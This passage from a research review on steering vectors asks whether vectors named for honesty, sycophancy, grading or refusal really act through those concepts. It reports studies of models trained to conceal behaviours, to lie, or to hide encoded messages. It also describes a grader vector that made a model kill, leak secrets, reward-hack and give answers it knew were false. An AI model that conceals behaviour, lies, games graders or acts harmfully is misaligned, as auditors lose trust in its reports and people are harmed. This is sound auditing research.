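The poor results for honesty steering from Anthropic and AuditBench are not fully independent, because AuditBench took its contrast pair from the Anthropic study. A single badly chosen example could have weakened the vector in both. Herbster and colleagues attribute their better results largely to better data and a better layer. Compared with the AuditBench tool, they used 50 scenarios instead of one pair, averaged over whole responses instead of taking the last token, and steered at layer 26 instead of 40. They also used selective rules, which they credit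 with part of their gain on AuditBench.

On MASK, at least, the selective rules can't be the main cause, since plain addition reached 77.1%. There is good evidence that the layer matters. In the team's own sweep, honesty peaked well before layer 40, and Góral and colleagues' results show how sensitive honesty is to which layers are steered. With the total strength held fixed, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 38.0 with the bell-shaped pattern. It scored 11.9, worse than with no steering, when the strength was spread evenly over a band around its best single layer.

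There is less evidence on the effect of the data. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried persona vectors, which the automated pipeline builds from many responses, and these did worse than the single-pair honesty vector. So more data alone doesn't seem to be enough, although the content of the examples may still matter. Running the old contrast pair at layer 26 and the new scenarios at layer 40, with the same rule and the strength tuned separately for each, would show how much each change contributes.

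### Honesty, confession or candour

The vector may also have a narrower or odder effect than its name suggests. Its training scenarios give some reason to suspect that it mainly represents confession. That would explain the AuditBench results, where the agent's goal is to get a confession, and it fits the false admissions that the original vector produced. It would explain the MASK results much less well, because stating a fact correctly under pressure isn't usually a confession.

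A candid tone is an even less likely explanation for the results on MASK, where an answer has to match the model's earlier one and a lie counts as a lie however frank it sounds. Tone could matter more in AuditBench, because a model that talks openly about itself gives an investigator more to work with, whether or not what it says is accurate.

Weaker attention to the prompt could account for much of the MASK gain. It might also explain some of the Among Us result, since the prompt assigns the model the role of impostor. It explains AuditBench less easily, because training, rather than a prompt, makes those models conceal their behaviour. A general effect on honesty would explain all four results, which no single alternative does. That counts in its favour, but a vector can have several effects at once, and a different one may dominate in each test.

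A related experiment shows how easily researchers can mistake another change for honesty. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training a model on either true or false answers about an author's gender, some of which contradicted the model's own reasoning. The model was then tested on unrelated questions, including 90 on topics that the Chinese state censors. Its behaviour on these questions changed in the same way whether the training answers were true or false, so something about the training other than honesty must have caused the change. Researchers could not have found this without the comparison with false answers, and honesty vectors need similar comparisons.

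It is also unclear whether the AuditBench models were lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model lies only if it believes something other than what it says. A model trained to deny a behaviour may have learned to do so without representing the behaviour at all. AuditBench verifies that its models show the behaviours, not that they believe they have them. It does report that the models often confessed before they were trained not to, which suggests some awareness. This evidence is stronger for the models trained on documents, nearly all of which confessed frequently, than for those trained on conversations, most of which didn't confess reliably even before that training.

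Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models for which there is better evidence of belief. One of them believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing their gender when asked directly. When the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the model uses the feminine "allée" and explains why in its written reasoning. The belief thus affects a task that doesn't mention gender, which is the kind of breadth the third test for a represented rationale requires.

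Lie detectors performed poorly on these models. Three detectors that use activations or token probabilities had a median accuracy of 81% to 85% on models prompted to lie, but only 50% to 65% on models trained to lie. Guessing would score 50%. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 82%, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. These findings don't contradict the steering results, because detecting a lie is a different task from steering a model away from one, but they do mean that success with prompted lies is weak evidence about trained ones. The 13 models would also be a good test for honesty vectors, because researchers know much more about what these models believe.

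### What an auditor can do with a confession

An auditor can use the vector without settling what it does. For example, one AuditBench behaviour is to hide messages about AI welfare, encoded as numbers, whenever the model thinks it is generating training data. If a steered model confesses to this, the auditor can switch the steering off, ask for some synthetic data and decode any suspicious numbers. Finding the messages would confirm the confession, whether it came from honesty, a habit of confessing or a partly memorised document.

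Bare confessions are much weaker evidence. In the blog post on their study, Cooney and colleagues report that the unmodified Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions about hidden goals, being trained to conceal things and gaming evaluations. Llama-3.3-70B is now old and fairly weak, and newer models may describe themselves more accurately, but every AuditBench result above comes from models built on it.

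The value of a confession depends on how much likelier it is from a guilty model than from an innocent one:

odds after a confession = odds before × P(confession | guilty) / P(confession | innocent)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor gives a model a 1 in 14 (7%) chance of having a particular behaviour. Without steering, a model with the behaviour confesses to it 80% of the time, and a model without it confesses 20% of the time. A confession then raises the chance from 7% to 24%. Now suppose that steering raises the two confession rates to 95% and 60%. The auditor gets more confessions, including more true ones, but a confession now raises the chance only to 11%. A detailed, unprompted confession is much stronger evidence, because a model without the behaviour is very unlikely to produce the same details by chance.

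AuditBench can't directly measure how often steering produces false confessions. All its models have a hidden behaviour, so the agent is never tested on a model without one, and nine of its ten guesses can be wrong without affecting its score. An 83% to 91% discovery rate is therefore compatible with many false confessions. Adding unmodified models to the benchmark and penalising wrong guesses would show whether the new vector produces fewer false confessions than the original.

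Auditors can look for false confessions in a similar way. If the original model also admits to loyalty to Russia when steered with the same vector, the fine-tuned model's admission is weak evidence that it is loyal. Auditors can also use control questions. Cooney and colleagues paired questions about the user's gender with questions about the user's age and hair colour, which the models had no secret belief about. A vector that promotes honesty should change only the answers about gender, while one that promotes confession should produce admissions on all three topics. Asking the same question in a form where the honest answer is "no" would catch a vector that only makes the model more likely to say "yes".

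A model can also be trained, rather than steered, to report on itself. In April 2026 Anthropic published introspection adapters, a method that trains a model to describe behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. The method also works on models fine-tuned in quite different ways. The same checks apply to these reports.

Auditors can check only part of some confessions. For example, another AuditBench behaviour is secretly wanting users to become emotionally attached. An auditor can measure how often the model turns conversations towards an emotional connection, and whether it does so less when users object. If the model often turns conversations this way, that confirms the confessed behaviour but not the wish, because a model could have learned the same habits without representing attachment as a goal.

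## Whether the concept a vector is named after causes its effect

Researchers name a steering vector after the difference they put into its contrast pairs. Herbster and colleagues therefore call theirs an honesty vector, although some of its effect may come from confession or from weaker attention to the prompt. The same doubt applies to every trait vector, because a change in behaviour is consistent with many accounts of what the vector represents.

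*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes an experiment in which researchers asked three chat models to check arithmetic and looked for the part of the activation that controlled the verdict. They found one that could turn wrong verdicts into right ones. Although this effect suggested a representation of arithmetic truth, the researchers had found the model's leaning towards one verdict. On new problems, a probe of that part did no better than chance at telling whether the arithmetic was correct, while a second probe predicted the model's verdict every time. Steering this leaning in the right direction corrects the verdict regardless of what the model represents about the sum.

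A vector can also include things its name doesn't mention. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compared function vectors taken from open-ended questions with vectors for the same concept taken from multiple-choice questions. The two were nearly perpendicular, though each could make the model perform the task. Much of each vector's direction evidently came from the question format.

### What a random vector can rule out

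To test whether the named concept causes a steering vector's effect, researchers apply a control vector in the same way, usually a random one of the same length, and compare the results. If the control changes the behaviour just as much, the concept isn't causing the effect.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger.

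Passing the test proves much less. Beating a random control shows that the vector's direction matters, but not that the concept it is named after causes the effect. The random control has almost nothing in common with the vector under test, because the cosine between a random direction and any given direction in a space with d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. For Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 numbers per activation, that is 0.014. Vectors for other concepts could therefore beat the random control too. If a vector is meant to reduce sycophancy and the test counts how often the model disagrees with a mistaken user, a vector for rudeness, or for starting answers with "No", could also pass.

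Vectors of equal length can also differ greatly in how much they affect the model, depending on their direction. A vector computed from real activations is likely to point along directions in which activations vary, so it may have a larger effect than a random vector of the same length for reasons unrelated to its concept.

### Controls built from the same contrast pairs

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, tried to fix both problems. In their main test, they added a difference-of-means vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and measured the change in logit difference on 128 items.

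To give every vector the same dose, they adjusted its strength until it disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by a fixed amount:

κ = average over unrelated prompts of KL(output without steering ‖ output with steering)

KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Each vector's κ had to be between 0.09 and 0.11. The team chose the strengths without looking at the sycophancy scores, so tuning could not favour the real vector.

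They then made 320 control vectors of each of three kinds. Fully random vectors could point anywhere. Subspace vectors were random mixtures of the eight directions in which the activations varied most. For sign-flipped vectors, the team started with the differences d₁ to dₙ from the contrast pairs and reversed each one at random before averaging:

real vector = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n

sign-flipped vector = (±d₁ ± d₂ ± … ± dₙ)/n

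Reversing a pair's difference swaps its sycophantic and non-sycophantic sides. A sign-flipped vector therefore uses the same texts and method as the real one, but its pairs are no longer labelled consistently. The real vector's average effect was 4.23.

| Control vectors | 95th-percentile effect | Stronger than the real vector | Spread of cosines with the real vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
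| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 | 25% |

The real vector beat every fully random and subspace vector, but four sign-flipped vectors beat it, which was enough to fail the comparison at the 1% threshold the team had fixed in advance. This failure doesn't show that the labels hardly matter, because the sign-flipped vectors often kept much of the original direction. The four that beat the real vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close to being copies.

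For example, suppose that ten contrast pairs all give exactly the same difference, d. If random flipping leaves seven positive and three negative, the average is 0.4d, which is shorter than d but points in the same direction. Increasing the steering strength makes up for the lost length. Only an even split removes the concept, because any other split gives d or its exact reverse once rescaled.

Real differences only partly agree. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosines is then roughly

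A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the real vector scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A measures how much of a typical difference lies along the real vector. It was 0.61 here, close to the measured spread of 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem. Across 21 combinations of behaviour, layer and Qwen model, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

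Braun and colleagues found that steering is more reliable when the differences within contrast pairs agree in direction. But greater agreement also makes A larger and leaves more of the concept in a sign-flipped control. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the cosines with any such comparison. Calculating both takes a line of algebra and no further runs of the model.

The team also pooled all 960 control vectors to see how the effect depends on similarity to the real vector.

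| Cosine with the real vector | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The direction clearly matters, since vectors pointing the other way reversed the effect, but the exact direction matters much less. Vectors with a cosine of 0.30 to the real one produced nearly three-quarters of the effect, even though only 9% of their squared length lies along it. An auditor therefore can't infer that the model represents sycophancy along this particular vector, because many quite different vectors would have reduced the score nearly as well. However, the three kinds of control differ in more than their cosines, and these figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

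### Less sycophantic or just more contrary?

A model can become less sycophantic by correcting users' mistakes or by contradicting every user. To tell these apart, Luo and colleagues turned each of 64 facts into two prompts, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They tested vectors in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and scored each model in two ways.

Scores with mistaken users improved in all four combinations of model and scoring method, which is the result a paper on sycophancy would normally report. In three of them, scores with correct users fell, which looks more like general opposition to the user than factual correction. This may be partly because the desired answer in the team's contrast pairs began with "No" and the undesired one with "Yes". The exception was Qwen when the team scored complete answer choices. Its score rose with both kinds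 of user, but its accuracy with mistaken users fell from 79.7% to 78.1%.

The written answers did not match the scores, on which DeepSeek had seemed merely contrary and Qwen had done best. According to three human raters, steering made DeepSeek give correct facts more often when users were mistaken, by 17 points, and no less often when they were right. Qwen hardly changed. The team also tried a judge model, Gemma 3 27B, but it agreed too poorly with the raters to be relied on. Gemma is a fairly weak judge by current standards, but most results on steered free text depend on some judge model, and few studies check theirs against people.

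The sycophancy vector also failed on its weakest prompts. The seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was −1.5, which was in the wrong direction and no better than the control vectors' result. The team doesn't know how sensitive that part of the test is, so the failure is inconclusive. On new factual claims, steering raised Qwen's score by 0.37 and lowered Gemma's by 0.13. Accuracy did not improve reliably in Qwen, Gemma or DeepSeek.

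Some vectors did pass these strict tests, which would be of little use otherwise. A vector for continuing English text in French passed the full comparison in both Qwen and DeepSeek, and one for reducing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three results assume that the two sides of a pair are interchangeable apart from the concept, and none would hold if that assumption were slightly wrong. Still, the French vector beat its controls by the widest margin in each model, and a change of language is easy to identify.

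### Looking for the concept inside the vector

Researchers can use control vectors to test a concept by its effects. They can also decompose the steering vector with a sparse autoencoder. If the vector adds a concept, the resulting features should include the one for that concept.

Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, tried this for 950 concepts from AxBench and CryptoBench, a set of concepts from computer security. Shukla made the vectors with four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B, and checked whether the matching feature was among the top 20 for each vector. The success rate was at most 0.4% in any of the 20 combinations of method and layer, and never significantly above chance. (For scale, if an autoencoder has 16,000 features, 20 picked at random will include the right one about 0.1% of the time.)

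Vectors computed analytically appeared to line up with the autoencoder's features, but mostly with those for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most and were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. To address this, Shukla proposes structural specificity testing, which requires a vector to change the behaviour and also to match the features for its concept more often than calibrated baselines do.

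The autoencoder may lack the right features, although a feature with a suitable name should often exist, because AxBench took its concepts from the labels of autoencoder features. But a label usually describes the texts that activate a feature, which is the kind of label *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) deals with. The feature may cause something else, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found such mismatches to be common. A vector that makes a model write about bridges might therefore consist of features that produce words about bridges, while a search by label looks for the feature that responds to them.

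It is also unclear whether an autoencoder can decompose a steering vector, which *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examines. Researchers train autoencoders on whole activations, but a steering vector is a difference between activations, so it may work partly by removing something. A standard autoencoder can't represent removal well because its features can't take negative values.

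Other reading methods can also miss what a vector does. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports function vectors that steer a task with more than 90% accuracy but produce incoherent words when read through the model's final scoring step. More flexible decoders explained only some of these cases. If a vector works as an instruction to later layers, it needn't resemble the concept those layers produce.

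At least one trait does show up in its vector. *symbol concept dissociation in sae steering* examined a direction that controls neuroticism and found that 11 of the 32 features closest to it were related to the concept, while none of the 32 was among the features that most strongly tracked a mere number. The direction still steered when rebuilt from its 32 largest features. It also steered when rebuilt from 128, but only about half as strongly. This doesn't overturn Shukla's result, because neuroticism is only one trait, and a broad one, whereas many AxBench concepts are narrow. But it suggests that the result depends a lot on the concepts and the labels. Shukla's figures are good evidence against assuming that a vector contains the feature it is named after, but much weaker evidence that steering vectors don't represent concepts.

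### One vector, four tasks

Naming a vector after a concept also assumes that the name holds at every strength. Hewitt set out to break this assumption in November 2026, and trained a vector v together with four strengths:

c₁v steers for task 1, c₂v for task 2, c₃v for task 3, c₄v for task 4

The vector steers for a different task at each strength, and only for that task. One such task is writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for a different task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. Neither result fits the linear representation hypothesis.

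Increasing the steering strength moves the activation along a straight line, and the later layers can respond quite differently at different points on that line. Because the activation space has thousands of dimensions, training can find a line that happens to pass through four useful points.

Hewitt optimised the vector to misbehave, whereas a difference of means comes from activations that the model produces in ordinary use, so one could object that nobody would come across such a vector by accident. Hewitt replies that trained vectors steer better and with less loss of quality than differences of means, that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that anyone who relies on "naturalness" should define it. Hewitt's result counts against the general claim that a direction that steers must stand for a concept. It doesn't show that an ordinary honesty vector stops corresponding to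 honesty at high strength, and Hewitt allows that some directions may be truly linear. But it does mean that researchers should check a vector at the strength they use. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama at several times the typical gap between dishonest and honest responses, so a check at a strength of 1 would provide little evidence about their results.

### The automated-grader vector

The blog post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector whose name is unusually hard to interpret. The researchers wrote 270 contrast pairs for Qwen3.6-27B. Both sides of a pair contained the same task, such as a simple coding problem, but one side said a script would check the answer and the other said a human would evaluate it. The vector is the mean difference between the two sides' activations at layer 36, just before the model begins to respond. The researchers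 added it at every token, with positive strengths steering towards the script side.

The pairs don't mention ethics, but the vector changed the model's behaviour in several tests of ethics. In role-play scenarios where an AI agent can kill a man named Kyle or leak company secrets, the model did so more often when steered towards the script and less often when steered towards the human. In text adventures, steering towards the script made it seek power and kill more. When a vampire attacked with a sword, the model steered towards the script shot the vampire, reasoning that this was usually the safest choice in such games, while the model steered towards the human tried supernatural charm.

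On TruthfulQA, the model also gave more answers that it had recognised as false. It sometimes reasoned that the question looked like trivia, where the expected answer is often a common misconception. On a coding benchmark that accidentally exposed the solutions, it looked them up in 15 of 100 attempts, compared with 6 when steered towards the human.

"Misaligned" is too simple a summary, though. Steering towards the script reduced deception and manipulation in the text adventures and slightly improved behaviour in a blackmail scenario. Steering towards the human increased sycophancy and, in one test, cheating on impossible coding tasks. Steering in either direction had no clear effect on refusals.

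### Splitting the vector in two

One commenter on the post pointed out that the prompts change two things together. The script checks whether an answer is correct, while the human rates how good it is. The vector could therefore represent who does the grading, what they reward, or both. The commenter separated these with four versions of 48 tasks:

| | Graded for correctness | Graded for overall quality |
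|---|---|---|
| Machine evaluator | MC | MQ |
| Human evaluator | HC | HQ |

Writing each label for the average activation in that condition, the two directions are:

evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]/2

criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]/2

They add up to MC − HQ, the mixture in the original pairs. The post's vector had a cosine of 0.76 with the criterion direction and 0.66 with the evaluator direction, and the two directions together accounted for 87% of its length. So the vector is a roughly even blend of "only the correct answer counts" and "a machine will grade this".

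The commenter also compared the vector with directions for other things it might represent. Its cosine similarity was 0.54 with a generic contrast between machines and humans that didn't involve grading, 0.34 with a contrast between mechanical and warm styles, and 0.27 with a contrast between benchmarks and the real world. It had no similarity to a direction for merely mentioning grading. Its similarity to a direction from ethical to ruthless behaviour was only 0.02, and the commenter concludes that the vector contains no strong "bad disposition". That doesn't follow, since Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to a vector's side effects. Later layers can turn a vector into something it doesn't resemble.

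The commenter then steered with each part after removing what it shared with the other, and with a random Gaussian vector of the same length as the original. Each entry in the table gives two results, first for steering towards the human and then for steering towards the script. For the separate parts and the random vector, the first result is for negative strength and the second for positive. The hacking gap appears to be the difference between an answer's score under a flawed grading instruction and its general quality.

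| Vector and strength | Killing | Leaking | Hacking gap | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.1 | 54% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 13 → 23 | 87.0% → 82.3% |
| Evaluator only, 0.1 | 72% → 72% | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 | 87.0% → 83.8% |
| Criterion only, 0.1 | 56% → 78% | 50% → 92% | 18 → 15 | 84.8% → 84.2% |
| Random, 0.1 | 66% → 72% | 78% → 62% | 18 → 17 | 84.1% → 85.1% |
| Original, 0.3 | 14% → 84% | 34% → 92% | 5 → 32 | 88.1% → 79.6% |
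| Evaluator only, 0.3 | 32% → 74% | 82% → 90% | 8 → 30 | 87.6% → 83.2% |
| Criterion only, 0.3 | 22% → 92% | 38% → 92% | 11 → 16 | 86.3% → 82.5% |
| Random, 0.3 | 54% → 36% | 94% → 48% | 17 → 14 | 85.3% → 85.7% |

Of the two parts, only the criterion part changed how often the model killed or leaked at a strength of 0.1. The evaluator part changed reward hacking about as much as the whole vector did. The commenter concludes that harmful actions depend on the criterion, while reward hacking, truthfulness and personality depend on the evaluator. The claim about truthfulness is the weakest, because at a strength of 0.3 the two parts lowered TruthfulQA scores by similar amounts. The killing and leaking rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 runs per setting, so differences of less than 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

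The random vector barely affected reward hacking, TruthfulQA or personality. But at 0.3 it changed the leaking rate by 46 points between one direction and the other, so an effect of that size on leaking says very little about graders. A control can evidently be reassuring for one behaviour and alarming for another in the same experiment. There was also only one random vector here, where Luo and colleagues used 320, and a single draw can't show how large random effects usually are. (Control vectors matter just as much in blackmail tests, which a later section covers.)

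The personality scores show a further problem with mixtures. On a scale from 0 to 100, the unsteered model scored 34 for Machiavellianism. The evaluator part raised this to 44, the criterion part lowered it to 27, and the original vector left it at 34. The post had reported an increase. If the two parts do have opposite effects, the size of the overall effect depends on how much of each the contrast pairs contain.

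### A belief, a persona or a machine-like style

The vector might change what the model represents about its grader. It would then act as evidence of which behaviour earns a high score, giving the model a represented reason for what it does, though one based on false information. The researchers accept that this explanation fits some of their results, such as the rise in reward hacking. The remarks about trivia questions fit it too. One commenter proposed a version in which training has taught the model to prefer a high score whatever the grader rewards. Another suspected that the model takes automated grading to mean that nothing real is at stake, so it treats every test as a game.

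The researchers favour a change of persona as the explanation. In an earlier post, *RL creates split personas*, they argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in a given context, along with its values and beliefs. Steering towards a script would then activate a ruthless persona that the model learned on automatically graded tasks. Their main argument is that a belief about the grader explains too little, because it isn't clear why a grading script would reward killing Kyle or being less agreeable. In the comments, one of them describes the likely cause as a "bag of misaligned heuristics" and doubts that Qwen often thinks about the grader.

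A sceptical commenter asked what could falsify this, since any new pattern can be explained as a further split between personas, and added that larger models don't show such broad misalignment. A comment under *RL creates split personas* describes a model of that kind, which pursued reward where grading was salient but seemed aligned elsewhere. It was also unusually aware of graders. Another participant thinks awareness of the grader matters in frontier models and cites experiments that appear to be from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another, and versions from later in training sided more with the grader. This is good evidence that beliefs about a grader can drive behaviour in a strong model, but not that they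 do so in Qwen3.6-27B.

Perhaps the vector has little to do with grading and just makes the model more like a machine. J Bostock and others questioned what it was doing. One commenter suggested comparing it with a plain contrast between robots and humans, reasoning that a stronger effect from that contrast would suggest a robotic persona. Another thought that Qwen associates the word "human" with honesty and cooperation, so steering away from it brings out the opposite. The researchers read words from the vector with the J-lens, a tool explained in a later section, and the results are compatible with this. The script side gave terms for computers and code formatting, and the human side gave words like "warmly".

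Two further experiments suggest that the machine-like reading is not a full explanation. In the first, the researchers made a vector by contrasting prompts that had a human grader with prompts that had no grader. Steering away from the human along this vector did not make the model more harmful in the role-play scenarios, so the mention of a script seems to matter. In the second, which was preliminary, steering with a contrast between an AI reward model and a grading script also changed some of the behaviours, though both are machines. The criterion part is further evidence against a full explanation of this kind, since it increased harm after the commenter removed its overlap with the machine-human contrast. The evaluator part's effects on reward hacking and personality could still come from a machine-like style.

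The two halves of the vector have different effects, so one of these readings is unlikely to explain everything. Simple experiments could narrow them down. The commenter has already built the generic machine-human direction and the mechanical-warm direction, and only needs to steer with them. To test for a belief about the grader, a researcher could add to the prompt that the script deducts points for harming anyone. If the model harms people because it represents harm as the way to a high score, the harm should fall. There is much less reason to expect a fall if the cause is a ruthless persona or a mechanical style.

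## Changing behaviour without changing the model's judgement

Refusal is easier to test than the grader vector because Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harm and refusal. A researcher can steer with either and check whether the model's judgement changes along with its behaviour.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Before a chat model replies, software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has the entire request available at both points, so missing information can't explain a difference between the activations.

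Requests that the model handled correctly formed two clusters at each position, one of harmful requests that it refused and one of harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused lay closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the instruction, but closer to the refused cluster at the end of the prompt. The activations therefore seem to reflect harm at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt.

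The team acknowledges that, given these clusters, activations at the later position could still reflect perceived harm, because the model might have misjudged the harmless requests it refused. They therefore turned to steering, computing a harmfulness vector at the end of the instruction and a refusal vector at the end of the prompt, each from the difference between the two cluster centres. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either vector made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests.

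There is also some evidence that part of the harmfulness representation exists before a model learns to refuse. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory blog post from 2026, extracted harmfulness directions from several stages of one model's training. Directions from late in pretraining, when the model had learned only to predict text, modestly steered the finished chat model in the expected way. Directions from later stages worked much better, so chat training either strengthens the representation or changes its direction.

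### The reply inversion test

Two vectors that both cause refusals might still do the same thing inside the model. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues used a "reply inversion task", in which judging a request harmful and tending to refuse it lead to opposite answers. In one example, the prompt states that the user wants to make a cake, asks "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Here "Certainly", which normally opens a helpful reply, means that the request is harmful, and "No", which could open a refusal, means that it is harmless.

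Without steering, the model answers "No". Steering with the harmfulness vector changes the answer to "Certainly", while steering with the refusal vector mostly leaves it at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that only the harmfulness vector changes the model's judgement.

There is strong evidence that the harmfulness vector changes the model's judgement of harm. A vector that only promoted words of refusal should have made "No" more likely, and one that only promoted words like "Certainly" would be unlikely to make the model refuse to give a cake recipe. A change in the judgement of harm explains both effects. The result also partly meets the third test for a represented rationale, because a single change altered the answers to two quite different questions.

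The evidence about the refusal vector is weaker, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word used to refuse. A commenter on the team's blog post pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, and asked whether the vector really produces refusal. The author replied that it mostly triggers words that mean refusal, which may be shallower than a true refusal. The author expected mixed results without the two set answers. The model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No".

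In an example from the team's conference slides, the model correctly answers "Certainly" when the request in the prompt is dangerous, and adding the refusal vector changes the answer to "No". The vector probably pushes the model towards "No" whatever the right answer is, since it is unlikely to have made the model represent a dangerous request as harmless. That push could hide a change of judgement in the cake example.

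Asking the question the other way round as well would help. The table gives the answers to expect about the cake.

| Effect of the vector | "Could this cause harm?" | "Is this safe?" |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on either answer | No | Certainly |
| The model represents the cake as harmful | Certainly | No |
| "No" becomes more likely | No | No |

If researchers ask only the original question, they can't distinguish a vector that pushes the model towards "No" from one that has no effect on its judgement. Another version of the question could use letters as answers, with their meanings swapped half the time, so that no answer sounds like a refusal. Researchers could also read the harmfulness direction while they add the refusal vector, a check that doesn't depend on words. Such checks are useful because a model's answers about a subject need not match its behaviour. For risk-taking, *Representational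 Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that largely separate directions control what a model reports about itself and what it does.

### How much of the effect passes through the judgement

A vector could change the model's judgement slightly and cause nearly all its refusals in some other way. The inversion task can't detect this, because it measures the judgement but not how much the refusals depend on it. Mediation analysis, a method from statistics, estimates that dependence. Applied to refusal, it has three steps:

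1. Run the model without steering. Record how often it refuses and, for each prompt, the projection p₀ of the activation onto the harmfulness direction u.
2. Add the steering vector and record the refusal rate again.
3. Add the vector once more, but reset the projection to p₀ wherever the judgement appears in later computation.

If u has length 1, the reset is

h_held = h_steered + (p₀ − h_steered·u)·u

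This restores the unsteered value along u and leaves the rest of the steered activation alone. The share of the effect that passes through the judgement is then

share = (R_steered − R_held) / (R_steered − R_unsteered)

where R is the refusal rate in each run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering raises refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 80%, and that the rate is 70% with the judgement held fixed. The share is (80 − 70)/(80 − 2), or about 13%. The other 68 points of the increase occur even though the model's measured judgement is the same as it was without steering. If Zhao and colleagues are right about the refusal vector, this is the sort of result it should give.

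The 13% has a narrower meaning than it seems to. It is the part of the effect that disappears without the change in judgement, and a different part may be what the change could produce alone. To find out, a researcher can leave out the steering vector and set only the judgement to its steered value. The results might look like this:

| Refusal rate | Judgement at unsteered value | Judgement at steered value |
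|---|---|---|
| No steering vector | 2% | 60% |
| Steering vector | 70% | 80% |

In this example, the changed judgement alone can produce 58 of the 78 points, or 74%, yet removing it reduces the effect by only 13%. The vector causes refusals by two routes, and either one alone produces most of the effect. Someone who calculated only the effect of removing the changed judgement would conclude that the judgement barely matters. A low share in both calculations is much better evidence that the behaviour bypasses the judgement than a low share in one.

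Both calculations assume that u captures the whole judgement. If the model also represents harm along other directions or at other tokens, step 3 leaves those copies at their steered values, and any refusals they cause count as bypassing the judgement. A poor probe therefore makes a model look as if it has no reason when it does. This is a practical worry, because Cooney and colleagues concluded that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. (The next section covers experiments that hold a larger part of the activation fixed.)

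The opposite error occurs if the steering vector lies partly along u, because step 3 then removes part of the vector as well as its effect on the judgement. At a cosine of 0.1, the loss is small. But the calculation would be useless for testing the harmfulness vector, because resetting the projection onto that vector's own direction removes the steering, so the share would be near 100% whatever the direction represented.

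The reset can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to harm, so the experiment needs a control run that resets a random direction. Finally, the steered and unsteered models soon write different text, so there are no matching activations to copy. Researchers can avoid this by scoring only the first token of the reply, or by running the unsteered model on the text written so far before each new token, as Cheng and colleagues did when they froze attention weights.

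### Several kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request requires a body or leaves out information the model needs. If steering vectors supplied the reasons for refusing, vectors for different kinds of refusal should have different effects. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 vectors, each from a different set of prompts, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six sets covered safety and policy, two covered things the model can't do, two covered incomplete or unanswerable requests, and one contained harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

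The vectors pointed in clearly different directions. In Gemma, their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues had found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across categories, but their categories were all kinds of risk. In the newer study, the safety vectors also resembled one another more than they resembled the other vectors.

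Despite these differences, all 11 vectors had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. Increasing a vector's strength made the models refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and this trade-off was about the same for every vector. The vectors differed mainly in whether the models refused by citing a policy, asking for missing context or deflecting the request more softly.

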